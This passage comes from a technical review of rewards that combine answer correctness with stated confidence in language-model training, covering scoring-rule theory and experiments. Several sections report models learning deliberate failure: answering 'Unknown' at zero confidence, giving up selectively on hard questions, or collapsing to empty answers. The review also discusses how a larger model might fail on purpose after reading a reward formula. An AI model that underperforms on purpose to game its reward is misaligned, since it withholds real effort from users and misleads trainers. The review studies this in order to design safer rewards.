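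The effect of the weak slope depends on the training algorithm. If all sampled outputs for a question state 5%, dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the full contrast between right and wrong answers. The contrast is lost when stated confidences vary within the group, the reward includes another term such as a length penalty, or the trainer skips the division, as Tan and colleagues do.

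Rewards can also differ in how strongly they encourage a model to check its answer. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies a forecaster who can make an effort to learn more about a fixed event. Among proper scores within fixed bounds, the one that gives the strongest incentive for this effort has a V-shaped payoff, lowest at the forecaster's starting belief. The quadratic score, which is the Brier score up to scale, can be arbitrarily far from this optimum.

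For a joint reward, the falling arm of the V would be a negative holding, so a safe reward can keep only the rising arm. That is a block of shares at one price. Take an answer with p = 0.5, and suppose a check will show with equal chance that p is really 0.9 or 0.1. The model can't find a better answer either way. Three rewards value the check very differently:

- Correctness alone adds nothing for it.
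- Correctness plus Brier has an honest payoff of p², so the check raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.41.
- A test that pays 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining raises it from 0 to 0.4.

The last reward gives the largest gain, 0.4 against 0.16, with the same range from −1 to 1. But it reveals only whether the model thinks p is above one half, and the trainer must know the starting belief to set the reward. Li and colleagues show that the quadratic score comes within a constant factor of the best rule for a designer who doesn't know that belief.

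### Building safe rewards from abstention thresholds

Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer also amounts to selling the model one block of shares. A model that answers buys 1/(1 − t) shares at t points each, so at t = 0.75 it spends 3 points on four shares.

Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model directly on this penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems, drawing a new t for each question and stating it in the prompt with the scoring rule. The model's refusals hardly changed with t, and it refused too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy, and switched to the average over all thresholds described earlier.

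The average can also give some thresholds more weight than others. If threshold t has weight w(t), the reward is

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt,  g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

Tan and colleagues prove that this is weakly safe for any continuous, nonnegative weights, provided the first integral is finite. In the share picture, w(t)/(1 − t) shares are for sale at price t, and the model starts with none. They also prove the converse, that every weakly safe reward with smooth f and g is, up to a constant, an average of this kind plus a fixed bonus for a right answer. Correctness-only reward has the bonus but no thresholds. A trainer who designs rewards by choosing weights on thresholds therefore doesn't miss any safe rewards.

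The choice of weights affects how much a confident wrong answer can lose. Weighting all thresholds equally in Kalai and colleagues' own units gives the Brier–log hybrid, which Sean Wu and colleagues proposed in *BAS* (2026). A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses 3.6 points, and the loss grows without limit as q approaches 1. A different team, Wu and colleagues, also weights thresholds equally but first rescales each test so that its rewards run from −1 to 1. A right answer then earns 2 points more than a wrong one at every threshold, and the average is correctness plus Brier, under which no answer can lose more than 1 point.

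Their second choice puts most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), and leaves out those below a small ε or above 1 − ε. This gives a logarithmic score with clipped confidence plus a bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε) for a right answer, with the total divided by the size of the bonus. The bonus is just large enough that right and wrong answers earn the same reward at the lowest confidence. With ε = 0.01, the slope of the expected reward for honest reporting at p = 0.1 is 0.52, against 0.2 for correctness plus Brier. A clipped logarithmic reward can therefore give a model more reason to work on hard questions than the Brier version does, although no finite bonus makes the unclipped logarithmic score safe.

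Some trainers want a model to abstain when its chance of being right is low, for instance where a falsehood could spread. Tan and colleagues suggest taking a safe reward and subtracting f(t) from the reward for a right answer and g(t) from the reward for a wrong one. A right answer then earns the same as a wrong one at confidence t, and less below it. They describe t as the threshold below which the model does better to abstain, but if the grader counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the real threshold is higher. With correctness plus Brier, a model that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly has an expected reward of (p − t)². Abstaining at confidence 0 earns t², so an attempt earns more only if p exceeds 2t. A trainer who wants the model to abstain below 50% should therefore set t at 0.25.

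### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Two strictly safe rewards can both make honesty optimal yet penalize errors in stated confidence differently. Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating confidence q when the true probability is p. For correctness plus Brier, this penalty is (q − p)², so overstating confidence by 0.2 reduces expected reward as much as understating it by 0.2.

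Other rewards penalize overstated and understated confidence unequally. A model that overstates its confidence buys shares for more than they are worth, and one that understates it passes up shares worth more than their price. If more shares are on sale at high prices than at low ones, overstating loses more, which Tan and colleagues call an underconfidence bias. If more are on sale at low prices, the reward has an overconfidence bias. They build two families of rewards, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, in which m(q), the density of shares on sale at price q, is proportional to 1/(1/k + q) and 1/(1/k + 1 − q) respectively. Both families approach correctness plus Brier as k shrinks to zero. As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches correctness-only reward and Underconfidence-k approaches the Brier–log hybrid.

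The table shows the slope of the honest payoff on a hard and an easy question, and the payoff lost by misstating confidence when p = 0.7. The last row is the clipped logarithmic reward with ε = 0.01.

| Reward | Slope at p = 0.1 | Slope at p = 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 | Loss from stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 1.15 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
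| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 2.13 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| Clipped logarithmic | 0.52 | 1.48 | 0.018 | 0.033 |

From the top of the table down to the hybrid, overstating confidence loses more reward and the incentive on hard questions gets weaker. These changes have the same cause, because the shares a model buys on hard questions are the low-priced ones. The clipped logarithmic reward doesn't fit this order because it has many shares at both ends of the price range. Away from the clipped ends, it penalizes overstating more than understating when p is above one half, and the reverse when p is below it.

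The lean also affects rounding. Suppose p is 0.75 and the model can only state a confidence of 0.5 or 0.9. The hybrid's average reward is 0.327 for stating 0.5 and 0.324 for stating 0.9, so the model should state 0.5 even though 0.9 is closer to p.

Tan and colleagues explain the bias as an incentive for a model that is unsure of its success probability, p. But uncertainty about p alone doesn't create a bias, because the expected reward is linear in p. A model that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should state 0.7 under every strictly safe reward. A bias appears when the model can't control its report exactly. If the stated confidence lands 0.1 above or below its target with equal chance, the best target for p = 0.7 is about 0.67 under the hybrid and still 0.7 under correctness plus Brier. This fits the use that Tan and colleagues propose, for models with limited capacity or difficult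 training. In their experiments, the models' biases mostly followed the order that the theory predicts.

### What a graded essay allows

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that if a payment rule never gives an expert a reason to recommend a worse action, it can strictly reward honesty only about the action's expected value to the firm. It can't strictly reward honesty about the spread of outcomes or the chance of a particular one.

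Suppose two actions have the same expected value, but the rule gives a higher average reward for an honest forecast of the more predictable one. If the predictable action then becomes worse by a small enough amount, the expert still gets a higher average reward by recommending it, which the rule was meant to prevent.

For an answer that is right or wrong, the limit costs nothing. The value is 1 or 0, its expected value is p, and p describes the whole distribution. An essay with marks between 0 and 1 is different. Write y for the mark and let q be the mark the model expects. A trainer might reuse the familiar formula as y − (q − y)². Multiplied out, this is

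2qy − q² + y(1 − y).

The last term is zero when y is 0 or 1, but it adds up to 0.25 for marks in between. That is why the formula gave a certain half mark a higher expected reward than a 60% chance of full marks in the earlier example. Without the last term, the reward is 2qy − q², which is twice the simplest rule of this kind that Oesterheld and Conitzer give. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is then the square of the expected mark. The certain half mark gets 0.25 and the riskier answer gets 0.36, so the answer with the higher expected mark now gets the higher reward.

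The stated number now carries less information, because a stated 0.65 can mean that the essay will reliably score 0.65, or that it has a 65% chance of full marks and will otherwise score zero. A teacher who wants to know the risk of failure would want a second forecast, the probability that the essay passes, with its own Brier penalty.

Suppose the model can write a safe essay that always gets a mark of 0.6, which is a pass, or a bold one that gets full marks 65% of the time and zero otherwise. Under the reward 2qy − q², where y is the mark and q is the model's forecast of it, accurate forecasts earn the bold essay 0.4225 on average and the safe one 0.36. The model also forecasts whether the essay will pass, and this forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.2275 for the bold essay and zero for the safe one. Subtracting the penalty at full weight leaves the bold essay with 0.195, so the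 model does better by writing the safe one. A weight below about 0.27 keeps the bold essay ahead, but pairs of essays with closer expected marks need a smaller weight, and no positive weight works for every pair.

The theorem rules out perfect incentives, but the loss in answer quality may be small. The Brier penalty on an honest pass forecast is at most 0.25, so with a weight of 0.04, the model can never gain by giving up more than 0.01 in the square of the expected mark. At an expected mark of 0.65, this loss is less than one mark out of 100, which many trainers would accept in return for a pass forecast.

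The limit still applies when the essay is graded on separate right-or-wrong criteria. Each criterion's reward favors the essay most likely to meet that criterion, but the sum of the rewards can favor an essay that meets fewer criteria on average. Suppose there are two criteria, and the model states a confidence for each and earns correctness plus Brier on both. An essay that is certain to meet one criterion and fail the other earns 1. An essay with a 60% chance of meeting each earns an expected 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, although it meets 1.2 criteria on average.

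Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a method from Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) for getting around the limit. The expert forecasts the outcome of every action, and the firm chooses at random, usually taking the best action but giving each of the others some chance. The firm then divides the expert's score by the probability of choosing the action it took. The score for an action with a 5% chance is therefore multiplied by twenty, so the expert gains nothing by steering the firm towards predictable actions. The method assumes a fixed list of actions, but a model that writes its own essays could fill the list with predictable ones.

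### Several answers, each with a confidence

A doctor may want three possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Shuford and colleagues give a constant bonus when a list contains the right answer. In share terms, this bonus is a free share in every listed answer.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* uses a similar reward to train language models. The model writes K different answers with a confidence for each, and the reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. Averaging gives each answer's penalty a weight of 1/K. With three answers, if the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward rises with each answer's probability p of being right, at a rate of 2/3 + 2p/3. This rate is always positive, so the model can't gain by making an answer worse. If it chooses from a fixed set of candidates, its expected reward is highest when it gives the three most likely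 to be right.

The reward can favor a worse line of reasoning over a better one, as the limit predicts. Suppose a question has one right answer. The model could follow one idea in depth, find a candidate with p = 0.55, and add two with no chance of being right. Or it could look more broadly and find three candidates with p = 0.2 each. The broad list contains the right answer 60% of the time and the narrow list 55%, but the narrow list has the higher expected reward, 0.47 against 0.44, because its confidences are easier to get right.

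In the experiments, Qwen3-8B gave three answers per question. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that can have several correct diagnoses, the model trained with this reward averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per list, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer and one confidence. Its first diagnosis was correct less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%. This may be partly because the reward credits a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list.

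When the researchers removed supporting paragraphs from trivia questions, the three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, so an honest model would usually state confidences that add up to much less than 1. The trained model's confidences still added up to 1, and the calibration error of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 after single-answer training. The researchers attribute this to a habit from before the training. Lower totals would have earned more reward, but the model didn't explore enough to learn them.

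## What models did when trained on joint rewards

Training may not find the best output under a reward, because a model learns only from the outputs it writes. The model might therefore keep trying to answer correctly under a reward that favours deliberate failure, or lose accuracy under a reward that favours trying. Three research teams have trained small language models on joint rewards and compared them with copies trained for correctness alone.

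### Correctness plus Brier

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a trivia set in which each answer needs facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the needed ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess. One copy of the model was rewarded only for correctness, with 1 point for each right answer. The other wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and earned c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The team repeated the comparison with two other models and, separately, with 15,000 mathematics problems.

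| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, joint reward | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after mathematics training, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
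| Qwen2.5-7B after mathematics training, five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The joint reward lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points in all four comparisons on the training subject. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions and a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true drop could be small or zero. Each question in that test came with both paragraphs needed to answer it. Selective failure would show more clearly on questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training. On 500 such questions, the joint-reward copy got 44.4% and the other copy got 46.0%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

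The improvement in calibration is far too large to be due to chance. After training on correctness alone, the model stated a confidence above 90% for almost every answer. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the joint reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

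Calibration on unfamiliar subjects was less reliable. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the joint-reward copy had a calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only copy. Both copies got about 91% right, so the correctness-only copy's habit of claiming near-certainty made it look well calibrated. On SimpleQA, where both got about 12% right, the same habit gave it an error of 0.88, compared with 0.34 for the joint-reward copy.

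The copy trained on the joint reward was more accurate across the six other tests, almost entirely because of two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy was 46.8% before trivia training, 38.6% after training for correctness alone, and 45.4% after training on the joint reward.

### Rewards that taught models to give up

Damani and colleagues also further trained the copy already trained for correctness, this time with only the Brier penalty, applied to the whole output. The model soon wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero on HotpotQA and the six other tests.

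A small prediction task tested a reward of correctness plus the logarithmic score. The model sees up to five past draws from five outcomes with hidden probabilities and must predict the next draw. The prompt also lets it answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it is really unsure. The model trained with the Brier version of the reward predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic version answered −1 nearly every time and predicted no draws correctly.

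Giving up may have earned the most reward on every question in this task. If all sets of five probabilities are equally likely at the start, an outcome that appears in five draws in a row has a (5 + 1)/(5 + 5), or 60%, chance of appearing again. Under the logarithmic version, trying earns more reward than giving up only above 65%. On the same assumption about the probabilities, a perfect forecaster would be right about 33% of the time, so the Brier-trained model had almost nothing left to learn.

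On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did far less harm. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate failure. The HotpotQA test can't rule out that the model deliberately failed only questions it was likely to get wrong, because every question came with both paragraphs needed to answer it. But on the six other tests, several of which were hard, the model averaged 53.6%. A model that gave up whenever its chance of being right was below 65% would have scored much lower.

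Tan and colleagues did find selective failure. They trained three small models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Gemma 4 E2B. The fullest results are for Qwen 2.5, which they trained separately on four datasets:

- BigMath, a broad collection of mathematics problems, which they sorted by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had solved them.
- DeepMath, a harder collection, which they sorted by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings.
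- HotpotQA with all its paragraphs.
- A modified HotpotQA, in which easy questions keep both needed paragraphs, medium ones lose one and hard ones lose both.

Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 questions and eight outputs per question. The table gives the percentage of right answers, in the order easy, medium, hard. The HotpotQA test contains only questions that the dataset's makers labelled hard.

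| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
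| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues report that by the last training step, the model sometimes gave a reply such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting the question. On DeepMath, its average stated confidence after training with the k = 2 reward was 0.5%, the lowest value the set-up allowed. Its calibration error was 0.005, compared with 0.57 after correctness-only training.

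### Where the thresholds fail

On modified HotpotQA, the model lost more right answers under the reward with the higher predicted threshold. With the k = 2 reward, which has a predicted threshold of 50%, it lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. With correctness plus the logarithmic score, which has a predicted threshold of about 65%, it lost 68%, 85% and 90%.

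BigMath is harder to explain. The model got 32% of the hard third right, so its chance of success was probably below 50% on most of those questions, yet it kept trying to answer them under the k = 2 reward. In Tan and colleagues' figures, its accuracy on the hard third was 0.3185 and its average Brier penalty was 0.21, so its average reward there was 0.3185 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.10. Answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 would have earned about zero. Doing so on the whole hard third would have raised the model's average reward on BigMath from 0.38 to about 0.42. The reward therefore did favour giving up on those questions, but the model didn't learn to do so in training.

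A cruder rule fits all eight results for the two unsafe rewards that include correctness. It predicts severe damage when the model's average accuracy over the whole dataset, after correctness-only training, is below the threshold. That average is 67% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, just above both thresholds, and neither reward did much damage there. It is 42% on DeepMath and on modified HotpotQA, below both thresholds, and the damage was severe. The rule rests on only four datasets and was found after the results were known, so it needs a fresh test. A plausible explanation is that "Unknown" is the same reply to every question, so the model can learn it as a single habit, which training strengthens if it earns more reward on average than trying to answer.

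A model can fail selectively only if it can tell hard questions from easy ones. In modified HotpotQA, it can see when a paragraph is missing, but ordinary HotpotQA has no such obvious cue. After training on ordinary HotpotQA with k = 2, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If every question looks about 65% likely to succeed, trying has a higher expected reward than not trying at k = 2, and about the same expected reward under the logarithmic version.

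This can't explain BigMath, where the same figure was 84%. The model could tell the hard questions from the easy ones and still answered them. One likely reason is that it almost never wrote "Unknown", and training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. If it writes "Unknown" once in 10,000 outputs, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight will contain that reply.

Accuracy may also have risen too fast for the habit to form. After an earlier round of fine-tuning on the output format, the model's accuracy with the same prompt had fallen from 56% to 25% on BigMath and from 32% to 16% on DeepMath. Failing was therefore rewarded on both datasets when reinforcement learning began. Recovering the lost ability was enough to pass 50% on BigMath, but even full training for correctness reached only 42% on DeepMath.

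Damani and colleagues suggest that model size matters too. Their 7-billion-parameter model kept 59.5% accuracy under the logarithmic version after training on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, while Tan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model fell to 20% on comparable easy questions. The two experiments also differ in learning rate, number of training steps and how the model was updated, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

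### Strategy or the pull of the gradient

Qwen 2.5 learned to fail on hard questions and try on easy ones without being given the scoring formula. Tan and colleagues told it in the prompt to maximise its score, and that higher confidence raises the score of a right answer and lowers that of a wrong one. The model couldn't have worked out from this that failing could earn more than trying at k = 2 but not at k = 1. Since it gave up on DeepMath at k = 2 and kept trying at k = 1, the difference must have come through the training updates.

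A small example shows how the updates could do this without any plan. In it, a model produces eight outputs for a hard question. One is right, six are wrong and one is "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Early in training, the model states 90% confidence for all seven attempts. Later, it states 15%. The table shows each output's reward minus the group average. Training makes outputs with positive values more common.

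| Output | k = 2, attempts at 90% | k = 2, attempts at 15% | k = 1, attempts at 90% | k = 1, attempts at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +2.07 | −0.36 | +1.47 | +0.26 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.53 | +0.04 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| "Unknown" | +1.09 | +0.09 | +0.48 | −0.02 |

At first, both rewards make "Unknown" more common, because confident errors lower the average reward. Once the model states low confidences, training at k = 2 makes the right answer less common, because a right answer earns less than a wrong one when the stated confidence is below 25%. Training at k = 1 instead makes the right answer more common and "Unknown" slightly less common.

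So the gradient is enough to explain the results, without assuming that the models reason about their reward. The models' written outputs show no sign of such reasoning either, though this is weak evidence because written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer. In the one logarithmic-score output that Damani and colleagues print from their prediction task, the model justifies its answer of −1 by writing that "there is no data to predict the next draw".

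Even when a model reasons its way to the right answer and then gives a wrong one, it may not be following a strategy, as another of Damani and colleagues' experiments shows. They fine-tuned a model on 500 examples with better uncertainty analyses, then trained it on mathematics with the correctness plus Brier reward. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, against 50.9% without the fine-tuning. When they read the outputs, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. The reward gave it no incentive to answer wrongly. It had picked up a habit of answering with numbers, and adding a line to the prompt that warned against this for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

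A more direct test would state the formula in the prompt and change it without further training. A model that follows a trained habit would behave as before. One that works from the formula would start failing on purpose at questions it has less than a 50% chance of getting right when told that k = 2, and stop when told that k = 1. This matters for safety because a habit has to appear in training before it can spread, which gives a trainer who tracks accuracy by difficulty a chance to catch it, while a model that reasons about the formula could fail on purpose the first time it reads one. Larger models are more likely to be able to do that, and the largest model in any of these experiments has 8 billion parameters.

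### Accuracy lost under safe rewards

Safe rewards sometimes lower accuracy too, most clearly with the Brier–log hybrid. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the hybrid did little harm on three datasets, but on DeepMath the model got only 26% right, against 42% when rewarded for correctness alone. The theorem shows that this reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, so the drop must come from something the theorem doesn't cover.

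One possible explanation is that safe rewards give only a weak incentive on hard questions. The table shows how fast the honest payoff rises with p at p = 0.16, the model's accuracy on DeepMath when reinforcement learning began. The light logarithmic term is the logarithmic term divided by ln 202. It was safe in this experiment because the model couldn't state a confidence below 1/202.

| Reward | Slope of honest payoff at p = 0.16 | Final accuracy on DeepMath |
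|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 42.4% |
| Correctness and light logarithmic term | 0.69 | 43.3% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.49 | 42.9% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 0.32 | 40.6% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.23 | 39.2% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.17 | 26.4% |

Accuracy is lowest where the slope is lowest, but the last drop in accuracy is too large for the slope alone to explain. The hybrid is also the only reward in the table with a very large penalty for confident errors. A wrong answer at the highest confidence the model could state loses 4.3 points under the hybrid, compared with about 1 point under correctness plus Brier. When training began, the model's average stated confidence on DeepMath was 93%, so its errors were heavily penalized and answering "Unknown" had a large early advantage.

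The formatting reward may have made this worse. Tan and colleagues added up to 2.8 points for correctly formatted output, and they scored any answer without a stated confidence as if the model had given the worst possible confidence. A long solution that runs past the length limit can therefore lose the formatting points and take the full penalty for a confident error, while "Unknown" is always short enough. At p = 0.16, an honest attempt scores only 0.014 points more than giving up under the hybrid, and 0.026 more under correctness plus Brier. Giving up could therefore score higher on average if about one attempt in 500 ran past the limit under the hybrid, or one in 150 under correctness plus Brier. This is a conjecture, which a trainer could test by removing the formatting reward or raising the length limit.

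Lee and Lee (2026) also found, in *RL-ARC*, that training on correctness plus Brier reduced accuracy. They compared it with correctness-only training and with their own reward, also called RL-ARC. They used two Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model, training subject and tests | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier | RL-ARC |
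|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, same subject | 41.2 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, same subject | 55.6 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics, same subject | 33.2 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, same subject | 39.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, other subjects | 43.5 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, other subjects | 51.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
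| Llama-8B, mathematics, other subjects | 46.0 | 40.5 | 42.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, other subjects | 45.4 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |

In every row, the result for correctness plus Brier lies between the untrained model's and the correctness-only model's. The joint reward produced smaller gains in accuracy than training for correctness alone, and smaller losses on other subjects. The model seems to have changed less in the same number of steps, as it would under a weaker incentive. Deliberate failure would have lowered accuracy on other subjects too, rather than preserving more of it. If this reading is right, longer training should narrow the gap on the training subject.

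RL-ARC asks the model for a second number, r, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. From the usual joint reward, it subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. Lee and Lee present it as a way to improve calibration with less loss of accuracy, and their results showed both. On other subjects, for example, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.16.

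But the new reward isn't proper. If both multiples are 1 and the model chooses r to lose as little as possible, its best stated confidence is p/(1 + p(1 − p)). A model with an 80% chance of being right should then state 69%, and one with a 50% chance should state 40%. The best answer still earns the most, so the reward distorts only the confidence. The reward probably helped because the models were still overconfident, so lowering their stated confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. A model that was already calibrated would learn to understate its confidence.

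Lee and Lee tested the two penalties separately, which gives a rough idea of how much results can vary for reasons other than incentives. The model can always avoid losing anything by stating r = 0 when only wrong answers are penalized, or r = q when only right answers are. In theory, then, either penalty alone leaves the best answer and confidence the same as under correctness plus Brier. Yet accuracy on other subjects was 47.1% and 47.5% with the single penalties and 46.0% without either. Differences of a point or so between joint rewards may therefore come from chance or from the path training takes, but the Llama model's loss of 7.4 points in mathematics is much larger.

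All these experiments use questions with short answers that a program or another model can check, and most of the training runs last a few hundred steps. Tan and colleagues report that their results for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 largely agree with the theory, but they trained Gemma 4 on one dataset for only 60 steps. Longer tasks, such as writing a program over several hours, would give a model more ways to lower its own chance of success and would require more work per attempt, so small margins in favour of trying would matter more.

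## Hedging as insurance against a wrong answer

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average, so it can gain by misstating its confidence even when the reward is c − (q − c)².

Economists model risk aversion with a utility function u, which assigns a value to each possible reward. The agent maximises the average of u instead of the average reward. If u is concave, each extra point adds less utility than the one before, so a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it. With u(x) = −exp(−x), for example, an even chance of 0 or 1 point has the same average utility as a certain 0.38 points, although its average reward is 0.5 points.

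### A sure prize in a guessing game

*Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with a two-player game. Each player chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice, and both win a prize x if the choices match. Each player also guesses the other's choice and wins another x if the guess is right.

Suppose a player thinks the other will choose A with a probability p above one half. If she chooses A and guesses A, she wins both prizes, worth 2x in total, with probability p and otherwise nothing. If she chooses A but guesses B, which she thinks is less likely, she wins exactly one of the prizes whatever the other player does, so the false guess insures her against a wrong choice.

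The sure prize has a lower average, so only a sufficiently risk-averse player takes it. Blanco and colleagues use the utility x^(1−r), where r = 0 means risk neutrality and a higher r means more risk aversion. The player hedges if

x^(1−r) > p(2x)^(1−r), which simplifies to p < 2^(r−1).

At r = 0.5, the player hedges whenever p is below about 0.71. This threshold is 0.57 at r = 0.2 and 0.87 at r = 0.8. At r = 0 it is 0.5, so a risk-neutral player who thinks A is more likely never hedges.

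Hedging can affect the choice as well as the guess. Choosing B and guessing A also wins exactly one prize, so a player who hedges has no reason to choose A over B. Blanco and colleagues also mention trust games, in which one player decides whether to trust another who may exploit her. A player who predicts exploitation is paid if it happens, and this insurance may persuade her to trust someone she otherwise wouldn't. When the researchers ran the guessing game with real money, many people hedged.

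### Why a risk-averse agent understates its confidence

Under the joint reward, f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q², so the agent's expected utility is

p·u(f(q)) + (1 − p)·u(g(q)).

At the best report, a small change in q makes no difference to this sum. A small increase in q raises the reward for a right answer at the rate 2(1 − q) and lowers the reward for a wrong one at the rate 2q, so

p·u′(f)·2(1 − q) = (1 − p)·u′(g)·2q.

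Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more reward. Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(f)/u′(g).

The agent's stated odds equal its true odds multiplied by the ratio of its marginal utility when right to its marginal utility when wrong. For a risk-neutral agent, this ratio is 1, so its stated confidence q equals its true probability p of being right. For a risk-averse agent, marginal utility falls as reward rises. At the same stated confidence, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the ratio is below 1 and the agent understates its confidence at every p between 0 and 1.

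With the Brier penalty alone, the formula for the odds is the same, as it is for any smooth proper score, but a right answer earns 2q − 1 more than a wrong one. This difference is positive above q = 0.5 and negative below it, so risk aversion pulls every report towards one half. The table gives the best reports for an agent with u(x) = −exp(−x).

| True success probability p | Report under the Brier penalty alone | Report under the joint reward |
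|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

At p = 0.7, an agent that reports its confidence honestly under the joint reward earns 0.91 if its answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If it states 0.47 instead, it earns 0.72 if right and −0.23 if wrong. Its average reward falls from 0.49 to 0.44, but the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 1.4 to 0.95. This risk-averse agent prefers to hedge because it values the hedged report as much as a guaranteed 0.34 points, and the honest report only as much as a guaranteed 0.26.

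In the share picture, a risk-averse agent that holds shares in its own answer reduces its risk by holding fewer, which lowers its stated confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, an agent with p below one half has sold its answer short, so it reduces its risk by buying some shares back, which raises its stated confidence. A safe joint reward, which removes the gain from deliberate failure, never leaves the agent with a negative holding, so a risk-averse agent can err only towards low confidence.

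### Why the answer stays the same

Risk aversion can push the agent towards a worse answer in the guessing game. A short calculation shows that this cannot happen under any reward that is at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one at the same stated confidence.

Suppose an agent replaces a worse answer with a better one and leaves its stated confidence unchanged, whatever that confidence is. The two possible rewards, f(q) and g(q), stay the same, but the agent is now more likely to get the larger one. Any agent that prefers more reward to less is therefore at least as well off, whatever its attitude to risk. Adjusting the confidence afterwards can only help further. So the agent's stated confidence may be too low, but it still gives its best answer.

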